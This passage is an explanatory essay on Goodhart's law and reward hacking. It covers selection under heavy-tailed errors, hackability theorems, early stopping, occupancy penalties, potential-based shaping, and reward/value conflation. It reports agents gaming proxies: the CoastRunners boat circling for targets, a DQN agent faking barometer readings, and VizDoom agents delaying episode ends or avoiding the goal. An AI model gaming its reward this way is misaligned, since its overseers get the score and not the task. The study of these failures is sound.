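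*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" In the example, that means predicting 2 when the score is 4. This corrects the forecast, but it can change the ranking of the robots only if some scores are more reliable than others. A robot that scores 4 on a single shift has an expected goal value of 2. If another robot averages 3 over 50 shifts with independent errors, the error variance of its average is 1/50, and its expected goal value is about 2.9.

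### When the highest scores carry no gain

Normally distributed errors are very rarely extreme. To see what happens when huge errors are more common, suppose that 10,000 robots have skills spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each robot's scan count equals its skill. But in one robot in a thousand, regardless of skill, the scanner sticks and adds 1,000 scans. If the company picks the top 200 robots by scans, their average skill is about 97. If it picks only the top 10, it gets the ten robots with stuck scanners, whose average skill is about 50, the same as if it had picked at random.

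El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a smooth distribution of errors can have the same effect. They let the goal lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The error follows a *power law*, which means that its probability density falls off as $x^{-\beta}$ and large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Now consider only candidates whose measure reaches a high threshold $m$. Among those with goal value $g$, the expected measure is

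$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid M\ge m,\;G=g]=m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

A candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, larger errors overshoot by more. So among top scorers, the goal value tends to fall as the measure rises. As selection tightens, the expected goal value first rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average of all candidates.

Exponential errors are an intermediate case. When such an error exceeds a given level, the expected excess is the same however high that level is. Beyond some threshold, the correlation between the count and the goal is therefore exactly zero, and selecting for higher counts leaves the expected goal value unchanged.

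How well a measure tracks the goal at the extremes depends on whether extreme scores come more often from exceptional goal values or from exceptional errors, so the goal's tail matters as well as the error's. If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and the measure improves under selection.

As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal among all candidates. Under this rule, even with a correlation of 0.99, the smallest fraction to select would be the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too pessimistic for some distributions. In one of their examples, where both goal and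 error follow power laws, it would set the limit at about one candidate in 256, but selection becomes counterproductive only at around one in four million.

All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is often unrealistic for event counts. A robot that spends its shift rescanning a box has a large error and, for the same reason, few deliveries. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then for high thresholds

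$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

When the goal varies more than the error ($a>b$), this fraction is positive and the expected goal rises without limit, even though the correlation among top scorers goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome *benign*. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, it is $-0.25$, so higher scores go with worse results. But the measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among all candidates, so the company could notice the problem before selecting anyone.

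Combining dependence with heavy tails is more dangerous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal has an exponential distribution, with a minimum of 0, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. At high thresholds $m$, the expected goal falls in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$, where $b$ now stands for the exponent of the error's power law. If $b=4$, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by eight. The decline is faster when $b$ is larger, even though a larger $b$ means fewer extreme errors.

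| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| Uniform | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is low | Falls to the minimum |

The two papers use different names for these outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the third row "strong" Goodhart because selection eventually does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "weak" and reserve "strong" for cases like the last row, in which the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that dependence can have a worse effect when the goal has no minimum. In their example, the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value.

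### Why nearly every proxy can go wrong

The additive model describes a choice among existing candidates. Training searches through policies, including ones that nobody has seen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a search could do harm. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the true objective. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

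$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, an agent can switch policies in a way that raises one reward and lowers the other.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the pair of points and owner's values is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two clean. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is *unhackable*, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. No set of rooms then earns more points than another while being worse for the owner.

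This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point and gives the owner 1 clean room. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, which on average earns 0.9 points and gives the owner 1.9 clean rooms. The first policy earns more points but is worse for the owner.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies in which action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, such as the set of all random policies. On such a set, a pair of non-constant reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all the policies the same way.

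The reason is geometric. Expected reward is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, the table of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of possible tables along which it rises fastest. Write the two directions as $u_1$ and $u_2$, arrows of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them. If they differ, a small step along $u_1-u_2$ changes the first reward in proportion to

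$$(u_1-u_2)\cdot u_1=1-\cos\theta>0$$

and the second in proportion to $\cos\theta-1<0$. Any difference in direction, however small, leaves a step that raises one reward and lowers the other.

This standard is hard to meet with rewards built from event counts. Leaving out an event, or getting the relative weights of two events slightly wrong, usually changes the reward's direction and so makes it hackable. The exception is when the task links the event counts so closely that the ranking of policies doesn't change. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

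Skalse and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for a finite list of policies. They state that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two policies on the list have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the occupancy measures do not all lie on a single line. For example, if the list has only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy that agrees gives the same ranking as the true reward, a proxy that disagrees is hackable, and a proxy that treats them as equal is useless.

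The theorem proves that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They also cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues tested deliberately flawed proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

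### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues study the path that training takes. The possible occupancy measures fill a *polytope*, the equivalent of a polygon in many dimensions. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between their directions, after removing any part of either reward that no change of policy can affect. If the angle is zero, all policies rank the same under both rewards.

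Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true reward rises too if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a boundary, where the agent has run out of time or some probability has reached zero. The path then follows the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may fall along it.

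The warehouse robot can show this with just two dimensions. Let it have 100 minutes, in which each delivery takes 10 minutes and each unnecessary extra scan takes 2. It earns 1 point per delivery and $w$ points per extra scan, and it starts by doing neither. As long as there is spare time, training raises both counts, adding $w$ extra scans for each delivery. Once the time runs out, more of one activity means less of the other:

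| Points per extra scan | Deliveries when time runs out | Deliveries at the end of training | Points at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 9.7 | 10 | 10 |

When each extra scan is worth 0.5 points, extra scans earn 0.25 points per minute and deliveries only 0.1, so the robot gradually gives up deliveries. At 0.15 points per scan, deliveries earn more per minute, so it gives up the extra scans. The final policy jumps from one corner to another at 0.2 points. Karwowski and colleagues find the same kind of jump in a task with two states and two actions.

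The table also shows why a hackable proxy may do no harm. Under the 0.15-point reward, 9.8 deliveries with one extra scan earn 9.95 points, while 9.9 deliveries with no extra scans earn 9.9, so the pair is hackable. But full training still ends with 10 deliveries, the best possible result.

In a larger task, the path can hit many boundaries, and true reward may start to fall at each turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along this path. The path's direction therefore moves further from the proxy's direction as training continues, making true reward more likely to fall.

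To see how often a decline occurs, they generated small grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, trees and random environments. For each, they drew two reward functions at random and blended them in varying proportions to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then increased the optimisation pressure from almost none to nearly full. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This rate includes drops of any size and comes from random reward functions rather than ones a designer would choose, so it isn't a forecast for real projects.

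Their remedy is to stop early. Suppose someone knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. For each step of training, they divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved in the polytope. Training stops as soon as

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, again without the part that no policy can affect. The left side equals $\lVert R_1\rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. Below the limit, that angle exceeds $90^\circ-\theta$, so at least one possible true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall.

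For the warehouse robot with 0.5 points per extra scan, $\theta$ is about 27 degrees, and the rule stops training when time runs out, at 9.1 deliveries instead of zero. With 0.15 points, it also stops when time runs out, at 9.7 deliveries, although further training would have reached 10. The rule misses this safe gain because it guards against every true reward that the angle allows.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The loss was smallest in the random environments, with a median of about 0.1%, and largest in the cliff-walking tasks. Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path because calculating it exactly was infeasible. The guarantee also fails if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, which someone has to supply from other evidence.

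### Comparing with ordinary behaviour

A designer may find it easier to specify what ordinary behaviour looks like than to bound an angle. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose proxies because they seem to work for ordinary behaviour. In one test case, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the true objective is to minimise total commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes.

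They therefore start from a *reference policy*, such as a model of normal human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation can fail because training reaches states that the reference policy rarely or never visits, where the definition allows any amount of disagreement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. A proxy that leads to mediocre results is not hackable under this definition if those results are no worse than the reference policy's.

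The remedy is to penalise policies for moving away from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring the distance by the *chi-squared divergence* between occupancy measures. With the tables scaled to add up to 1, and with $\mu_\pi$ for the new policy and $\mu_0$ for the reference policy, it is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1.$$

This is zero if the two policies visit everything equally often, and large if the new one often does something that was rare before. To see why it helps, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The true reward then splits into $r$ times the proxy and a remainder with no correlation to the proxy and variance $1-r^2$. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits how much the remainder can fall, which gives

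$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\; r\times\text{gain in proxy}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r=0.9$, and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If the agent's distance from the reference policy is $\chi^2=1$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations. At $\chi^2=4$, the guaranteed rise is only 0.03, and at larger distances there is no guarantee. With a weaker correlation, the agent must stay closer to the reference policy to keep the same guarantee.

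A common method for training language models on human feedback also penalises distance, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing occupancy measures instead, because these include the states that the actions lead to. They tested both approaches in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and language-model training, and occupancy penalties gave higher true reward in all four. Penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some settings, where they either failed to prevent hacking or prevented useful improvement. Because occupancy measures are too large to tabulate, a second neural network has to estimate the divergence.

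The definition of a proxy compares rewards for individual states and actions, not totals for whole episodes. In DoorKey, episodes with a key pick-up may succeed far more often than those without, but picking up the key and reaching the goal always happen on different steps. If one reward is given only for picking up the key and the other only for reaching the goal, their step-by-step correlation is slightly negative, so the key reward doesn't qualify as a proxy. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many rewards for intermediate events, even when their counts predict success.

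### A learner that fooled itself

A causal mistake can also occur when the reward is exactly what the designer wants. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small task about a dog in Scotland waiting for a walk. High air pressure usually brings sunshine and low pressure usually brings rain. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. Pressing a button on the barometer makes it read high at the next step but doesn't affect the weather.

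At each step the dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. If it leaves without a coat, it gains 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. If it leaves with a coat, it gains 4 points in rain and loses 8 in sunshine. It loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button.

In the first experiment, the pressure at each step was independent of earlier pressure, so the best strategy was to wait for a genuine high reading and then leave without a coat. After such a reading, the chance of sunshine is 82% and the walk earns 5.12 points on average. After a press, the reading is uninformative, so the chance of sunshine is 50% and the walk earns nothing on average.

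Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this task, ten times each. A2C, which learns only from the behaviour of its current policy, learned the waiting strategy in all ten runs and scored 4.15 on average. DQN, which stores past experience and learns from random samples of it, learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the barometer read low and then leave without a coat. It scored 2.05 on average. Both averages are close to the expected scores implied by the task's probabilities, which are about 4.12 for waiting and 2.06 for pressing.

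When DQN could see the pressure, it found the best strategy in all ten runs. In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one step to the next 75% of the time. With the pressure hidden, A2C again found the best strategy in every run, with an average score of 3.58, while DQN always chose strategies that involved pressing the button and averaged 0.87.

Ashton hypothesises that the algorithms behave differently because DQN's stored experience doesn't record whether the dog pressed the button before the barometer read high. The observation is the same either way, so good outcomes after genuine high readings would also raise DQN's estimate of the value of fake ones. A2C learns from its current policy, so a policy that presses the button would soon yield disappointing results. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the algorithms differ in other ways and DQN trained for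 100,000 episodes while A2C trained for 20,000. Ashton suggests repeating the experiment with a network that has memory, which could track whether the dog had pressed the button.

A count of high barometer readings would have been misleading here too. The count is correlated with sunny walks as long as the dog leaves the barometer alone, but pressing the button raises the count without improving the weather.

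### What the results take for granted

The results differ in what they assume about optimisation and in what someone must know in advance:

| Work | Kind of optimisation | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi | Selection of top scorers | The tails of goal and error, and how they depend on each other |
| Skalse and colleagues | Any (they ask only whether a harmful step exists) | Which policies are possible |
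| Karwowski and colleagues | A path close to steepest ascent | An upper limit on the angle |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Full optimisation in the definition, any policy for the guarantee | A reference policy and its correlation |

How closely an agent optimises a proxy matters most when judging whether the proxy is harmful in practice. Karwowski and colleagues used an algorithm that computes nearly optimal policies in small environments, but training a large neural network isn't guaranteed to get that close. A weak optimiser may never reach the point where the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues adopted their strict definition partly because they couldn't assume that agents find the optimum, and couldn't rule out a sudden improvement that changes an agent's behaviour.

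The theorems about policies also assume a fixed environment, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that an algorithm can change its environment once people use it. They simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shifted a user's preferences, and scored candidate algorithms with a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across the candidates, but the candidate that scored best on it achieved a goal value of 986, against 56,539 for the best available candidate. They present the simulation as an illustration, not evidence about real recommenders.

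People may also change the measure in response to what the agent does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes optimisation against a fixed evaluator from *co-adaptation*, in which people repair the evaluator and the agent then adapts to the repair. If the warehouse company changes its software to ignore repeated scans, it creates a new proxy, and an angle or correlation estimated for the old proxy no longer applies.

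Some errors in a measure are harmless. Wahi points out that adding the same constant to every score makes all of them wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. A scanner that adds five to every robot's total wouldn't affect which robot the company picks.

Wahi also shows that distance from the starting policy alone doesn't determine which optimisation method is more vulnerable. The evaluator may stay accurate in the direction of a large change, while a small change can exploit an error close to the starting behaviour. This is compatible with the guarantee based on chi-squared divergence, which limits the worst loss at a given distance but doesn't predict the actual loss.

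## What do agents learn when events are paid for directly?

An agent rewarded only for finishing a race may never finish by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often use *reward shaping*, adding rewards for intermediate events to speed up learning. They might reward a racing boat for each checkpoint, or a language model for each tool call. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that well-designed shaping can make learning significantly faster, while naive rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour. Rewarding each event is the most direct way to turn a count into a proxy, because training then pushes up the count itself.

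### Bicycle, ball and boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their description of their first attempts. They rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. If the reward was proportional to progress, a circle with a 50-metre radius would have earned reward for about 100 metres of progress per lap, even though each lap ended where it began. Such circles are also physically very stable, so the need to balance favoured them too.

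In a well-known robot soccer anecdote, designers reward a player for touching the ball, and the player learns to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. People usually trace the story to David Andre and Astro Teller. Their paper *Evolving Team Darwin United* doesn't report it, but does describe a scoring rule that guards against such behavior. They evolved a team of programs for the 1998 RoboCup simulator league and gave players some credit for approaching the ball and for kicking it. A kick earned credit only if the ball rolled out of kicking range. All of a player's kicks in a game could change its score by at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a full point.

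The best-known case is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing each pass to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That is a fair description of their effect, but the points were the game's own score, and OpenAI had not added them to speed up learning.

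### When the higher count belongs to the boat that never finishes

In a hypothetical race, a boat earns one point for each checkpoint it passes. A full lap passes 10 checkpoints in 100 seconds and ends the race. Three of the checkpoints lie on a loop that takes 12 seconds, and they reappear after the boat passes them. In 100 seconds the boat can go around the loop a little over eight times and pass about 25 checkpoints. It earns 0.25 points per second on the loop, compared with 0.10 on the full lap.

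An obvious repair is a bonus for finishing. Suppose the boat has 300 seconds, the bonus is 20 points, future points count as much as present ones, and getting to and from the loop takes no time:

| Plan | Checkpoints | Points with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finish straight away | 10 | 30 |
| Loop for 300 seconds | 75 | 75 |
| Loop for 200 seconds, then finish | 60 | 80 |

The bonus is big enough to make the boat finish, because the boat earns 30 points if it spends the last 100 seconds on a lap and only 25 if it spends them on the loop. But it scores the most by looping until those 100 seconds begin. Raising the bonus doesn't change this, since the boat can still collect it at the end. The boat would do better to finish straight away only if the bonus shrank by more than 0.25 points for every second of delay. A tester who counted only finishes would see one per race, the same as for a boat that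 went directly around the course.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that can't create a profitable loop. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

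on top of the task's own reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem states that the optimal policies are the same with this extra reward as without it.

To prove this, add up the extra reward over $N$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as the agent carries on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and it depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. Now let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. With the extra reward it becomes

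$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

This subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in $s$, so the best action stays the best. Since the identity holds for every policy, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes.

If $\gamma=1$ and the agent returns to its starting state, then $s_N=s_0$ and the sum is zero. In the boat race, the potential could be the number of checkpoints between the start line and the boat. Going through the loop might raise the potential from 4 to 7, so the agent earns 3 points. Returning to the start of the loop lowers it back to 4, and the agent loses those 3 points.

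Klassen gives a version of the bicycle problem with four positions in a row. The agent loses 1 point for each move between them and earns 100 for reaching the goal from the last position. If a designer adds 3 points for every forward move, a move forward and back earns $2-1=1$ point, so with enough time the agent gains more by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 2 points, but a move back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it would without any shaping.

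With discounting, the shaping reward collected around a loop doesn't sum to exactly zero. For example, if $\gamma=0.99$ and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent standing still 100 metres away receives $-0.99\times100+100=1$ point of shaping reward at every step. The agent has no reason to stay there, because the discounted total over an endless future is 100 points, the same as it would collect by going to the goal. In a log of undiscounted shaping reward, however, the total would keep rising for as long as the agent stood still.

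### What the guarantee requires

The potential can depend only on the state, so the state has to include everything the potential uses. In one of the tests that Klassen describes, an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues enlarged the state to record how many flags the agent had, and used the potential

$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag therefore raises the potential by $t/5$. This is payment for an event, but the agent can't repeat it, because it can't lose a flag and pick it up again.

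Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward when episodes can end in states with different potentials. A program normally stops giving reward when an episode ends, which leaves $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ in the sum, and the agent can influence this term by choosing how the episode ends. Suppose that $\gamma=1$ and the boat starts at potential 0. It can finish in the harbour, where the task gives 10 points and the potential is 2, or hit a rock far along the course, where the task gives nothing and the potential is 15. With shaping, the harbour is worth 12 points and the rock 15, so the boat learns to hit the rock. Setting the potential to zero at every ending restores the original values of 10 and 0, because the final step then takes back all the shaping reward that the boat collected on the way.

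Without discounting, Klassen also requires that the agent eventually reach an end state under every policy, because otherwise the sum doesn't converge. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the shaping formula must use the same discount factor that the agent uses to value future reward, because otherwise the potentials don't cancel.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of added reward can lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the task. Such a reward does harm in at least one possible task, but not necessarily in all of them. For example, a plain checkpoint bonus is safe on a course where no checkpoint reappears. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

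If the best policy doesn't change, the benefit has to come from faster learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how this works for learners that keep a table of $Q$ estimates. After a step with task reward $r$, a standard learner adjusts its estimate in proportion to an error. With shaping, that error is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\bigr]-\bigl[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\bigr].$$

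A learner without shaping would have the same error if its estimates were $Q+\Phi$. Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to starting the agent with $\Phi$ as its first guess, which experience then corrects. Shaping can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good that guess is. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, because the agent would then have nothing left to learn about how good each state is.

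### Paying events by their rarity

Choosing a potential takes knowledge of the task. Justesen and Risi (2018), in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, tried something that needs only a list of events. Their method, *Rarity of Events*, ignores the task's score and pays the agent more for an event the less often it currently happens. If $x_i$ is the number of times event $i$ occurs in a step, and $\mu_i$ is its average number of occurrences per episode over the last 100 episodes, the reward is

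$$R=\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\max(\mu_i,\,0.01)}.$$

An agent that moves 80 units per episode on average gets 1/80 of a point for each further unit, while an item it picks up once in 50 episodes is worth 50 points. The average count is treated as at least 0.01, which caps the reward at 100 points per event. If an event occurs exactly as often as usual in an episode, its rewards add up to 1 point, however common or rare it is. Repeating an event therefore becomes less rewarding over time, as with the satiation rewards that other researchers have used against *farming*, the repetition of a rewarded event in a cycle.

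Justesen and Risi tested the method in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom, and tracked 26 events. These were moving one unit, shooting, picking up health, armour, ammunition or any of ten weapons, killing with each of the ten weapons, and killing with any weapon. For comparison, they trained the same algorithm on the game's score. They ran each of the two trained agents 100 times in every scenario, including five versions of the Deathmatch arena that offered only one type of weapon and that neither agent had trained on:

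| Scenario | Trained on score | Trained on rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Health Gathering | 399 | 1,261 |
| Health Gathering Supreme | 305 | 1,427 |
| Deadly Corridor | 0 | 40 |
| My Way Home | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Deathmatch | 4,611 | 4,062 |
| Deathmatch, chainsaw only | 1,025 | 3,750 |
| Deathmatch, chaingun only | 1,487 | 2,852 |
| Deathmatch, shotgun only | 1,375 | 1,832 |
| Deathmatch, plasma gun only | 4,538 | 3,248 |
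| Deathmatch, rocket launcher only | 616 | 1,463 |

The Deathmatch rows show how similar scores can come from different strategies. In the full arena, the two agents' scores did not differ significantly. The agent trained on score went straight to the plasma gun and fired from cover. When the gun was missing, the agent circled the gun's usual location and its score collapsed. The other agent got kills with every available weapon and adapted better.

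The evidence for the method is weaker than the table suggests. Justesen and Risi trained each method only once per scenario because they lacked computing power. Their significance tests compare 100 runs of one trained agent with 100 runs of another, so they show that those two agents differ, but not that repeating the training would produce the same difference.

Deadly Corridor is one of two scenarios that show what the agent does when an event ends the episode. The agent has to get past six enemies to reach a piece of armour, and picking up the armour ends the episode. After the agent had learned to do this, it began walking back to its starting position, shooting as it went, before returning for the armour. Like the boat with the finishing bonus, it delayed the end to collect more reward.

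My Way Home is a maze with a piece of armour as the goal object. The agent learned to find the armour routinely, but late in training it began to avoid it and keep moving through the maze instead. This is unsurprising given the reward formula. Suppose the agent takes the armour in every episode and moves 20 units on the way. It earns 1 point for the armour and 1 point for the whole walk. If it then skips the armour and covers 200 units, it earns 10 points for movement, at least until the average over the last 100 episodes catches up. Justesen and Risi suspect that the agent would have gone back to the armour with more training, because the reward for movement was falling and the reward for armour was rising. They add that the agent might cycle between the two behaviours.

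None of this affected the score of 97.9 in the table. During training, the program saved a copy of the agent whenever its average game score improved, and Justesen and Risi tested the last copy saved. They therefore used the game score to select the agent, although it was not part of the reward. Anyone who used the method without a score to select by could end up with the agent that avoids the goal. The event counts revealed the change here because the researchers plotted movement and armour separately over training.

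### When a learned reward pays for the means

In their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned against rewarding subgoals, because "the agent might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal." Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) quote this warning in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and argue that a reward function can reward subgoals even if no designer decides that it should. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices, and people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A system that takes the choice at face value will treat vegetables as good in themselves.

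Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state, $r$, from its value, $V_*$. The value is the total reward that an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, over and above its long-run average. A proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of them:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*,\qquad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

Their main example has three states. From the waiting state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, which costs 1 point per step and where it can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal pays $M$ points and sends the agent back to the waiting state. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $M=100$ and only 3% conflation, the numbers are as follows (values are relative to the waiting state):

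| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal because it leads there in one step. An agent that keeps going to the goal spends 98% of its time waiting and averages 0.97 points per step in true reward and 1.0 in proxy reward. If it stays at the intermediate state instead, it earns 1.9 per step in proxy reward. Training on the proxy therefore produces an agent that stays there and averages −1 in true reward, the lowest possible.

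The formal result generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation above zero. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. The required values of $M$ and $\epsilon$ depend on the degree of conflation, so the result doesn't show that a slight error is dangerous in every task. In the example above, the agent goes wrong only when conflation exceeds about 2%. The proof covers only this three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can rarely revisit states with high reward but can easily revisit states with high value and poor reward.

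The damage comes from repeatedly rewarding the agent for being in a promising state, not from using value for shaping. Value would be ideal as a potential, because the agent would then receive the change in value at each step and would get no extra reward for staying in the intermediate state.

A second theorem describes how reward learning can produce such a reward. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program fits the reward function that best explains their choices, assuming that they judge only what happens within each clip. Suppose that they also consider what each clip leads to. If two clips start in the same state and end one step later in states $s_1$ and $s_1'$, a person then prefers the first with probability $\sigma\bigl(V(s_1)-V(s_1')\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The program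 fits this probability with $\sigma\bigl(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')\bigr)$. With unlimited data that links all the states, the only solution is $\hat r=V$ plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with $\epsilon=0.01$, the agent then gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

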